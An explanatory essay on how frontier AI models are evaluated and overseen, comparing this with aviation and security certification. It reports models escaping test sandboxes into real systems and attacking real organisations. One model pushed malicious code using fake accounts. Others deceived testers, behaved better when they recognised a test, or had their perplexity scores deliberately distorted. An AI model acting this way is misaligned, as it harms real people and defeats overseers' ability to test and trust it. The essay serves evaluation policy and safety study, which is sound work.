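An aircraft maker cannot choose its own objectives under DO-178C, whereas an AI developer sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. Outsiders may judge differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

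### What developers submit

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, so developers often switch off the safeguards that customers would meet. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups tested GPT-5 on skills such as planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. OpenAI also asked biologists and other specialists to try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve with a model whose weights anyone could download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible.

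A test result depends on the tester's skill and on the software around the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, warned that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

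In red teaming, experts try to defeat particular safeguards, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. This is similar to the penetration testing in a Common Criteria evaluation. In both, a failed attack is hard to interpret because the testers may have missed a flaw, as some 80 evaluations did with Infineon's library.

Alignment tests put a model in situations where it could deceive someone or go beyond its instructions, and record how often it does. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is good evidence that such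 tests can find problems serious enough to stop a release. But OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself, so a different company could have released a model with the same results.

A pilot project at OpenAI by Apollo Research, a British evaluator, shows what a safety case for an AI model might look like. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

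- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- It has not happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use means little unless the monitors work, because undetected attempts don't appear in it. Good test results mean less if the model recognised the tests. An assessor who counted four favourable findings as independent would make the mistake that Littlewood and Wright described for proof and testing, where one error can corrupt both.

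### Simulations that were real

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

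Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, so preparing for outside review helped expose a gap in the company's own review.

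Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The size of the search is reassuring, but the reviewer was one of Anthropic's own models, and it could misread the same evidence that the tested model misread if the two share a blind spot.

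Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, blamed the test environment, which had accidentally misled the models. But Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

In July, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm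 resulted.

Researchers at AISI later recreated the test in full simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That advice seems right, since a model that attacks because it wrongly thinks its targets are simulated does real damage.

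A small test can easily miss a rare event. If the worst behaviour occurs once in every 43 runs on average, another laboratory that does 43 runs has a 36% chance of never seeing it. By the formula for failure-free running, 43 clean runs would give 99% confidence only that the rate is below about one in ten.

In both companies' incidents, the test relied on a false assumption about isolation. Isolation is one of the few relevant properties that engineers know how to prove, as they did for seL4 and ProvenCore. Such a proof would still assume that the network was configured correctly, and the network at Anthropic's test partner was not.

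### Models that recognise a test

The opposite problem is a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. The system card (safety test report) for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs than before that the model recognised when testers were evaluating it. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

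Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will record misbehaviour in 1% of all tests. If a new version recognises 96%, the recorded rate will fall to 0.2%, even though the new version behaves no better with customers.

Even experts with access to the models can disagree about why newer ones do better on a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in versions of the AISI test, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

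Software certifiers have had little reason to worry that a system would behave differently because it was being tested. The flight-control computer on the Qantas A330 handled data spikes the same way whether or not engineers were observing it. If an AI model can tell tests from real use, testers can no longer assume that the two are alike, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem.

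Records of ordinary use partly avoid the problem, because ordinary use gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test awareness among the reasons why examining the finished model shortly before release is not enough. Two others are that the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer's own staff use the model, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Evaluators can study internal use, monitoring and procedures only from inside the company.

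### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, developers largely set the terms for outside evaluators. Contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic brought evaluators into their offices under looser terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-member METR team would have access like an employee's, and compared the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.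 Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A scope agreed in advance; assessors can ask for more |
| Control over findings | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in preset categories, and decides what falls in those categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information; for Apollo, an unfavourable finding is not reason enough |
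| What assessors may reveal about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether important findings depended on them | How redactions affected their conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI "requests" redactions, but an assessor has limited power to refuse, because disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive Transluce's complete findings.

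Anthropic's terms are broader on access but leave much to Anthropic's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly thanks to AI. Common Criteria laboratories also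 keep a product's source code secret, but a certification body reviews their work, and no public authority does this for METR.

OpenAI has drawn more criticism for its terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's part, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looked like contract work.

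The pilots can still produce useful evidence. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results, and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Few certifiers in aviation or railways have counted what a developer's checks missed, although RATP did something similar on line 14.

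### Amodei's proposed legislation

All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would make some of them compulsory for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would let the government block a risky training run and would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

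The power to block training would bring AI regulation much closer to certification in aviation and railways. It would also require the government to decide what evidence is enough, which current laws mostly leave to developers. Because there is no finished model to test before training, the evidence would have to come from earlier models, forecasts and the company's safeguards.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for new competitors. Anthropic has an interest in how such a law is written, and evaluators in every office would cost a small company proportionally more. But the waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

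Voluntary delay by one company seems to achieve little. Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This supports rules that bind every developer, though the estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check.

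### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

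Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gives the N continuations that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

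Anyone with access to the model can calculate perplexity with little compute, as often as they like during training. Perplexity is probably harder for a model to distort when it recognises a test, because it is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed text, not from the actions it chooses. It can also give early warning of rapid progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's figures to calculate that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

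Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

A developer might game a perplexity test by making a model look weaker than it is. Suppose the model always gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, so its perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the developer adds a step that lowers this probability to 0.5 and spreads the rest over the other words, the perplexity rises to 2. But the correct word is still the most likely one, so a program that always picks the most likely word gives the same answers as before. A regulator could forbid this trick, but would need access to the model and its code to enforce the ban. The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI tested on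 its own code, which outsiders do not have, whereas a public text might end up in a model's training data and make the model look stronger than it is.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable without changing its perplexity. The EU and California use a similarly indirect measure, training computation, but mainly to decide which developers their rules cover. OpenAI's limit would decide when a developer has to stop, so an error in the measure would matter far more.
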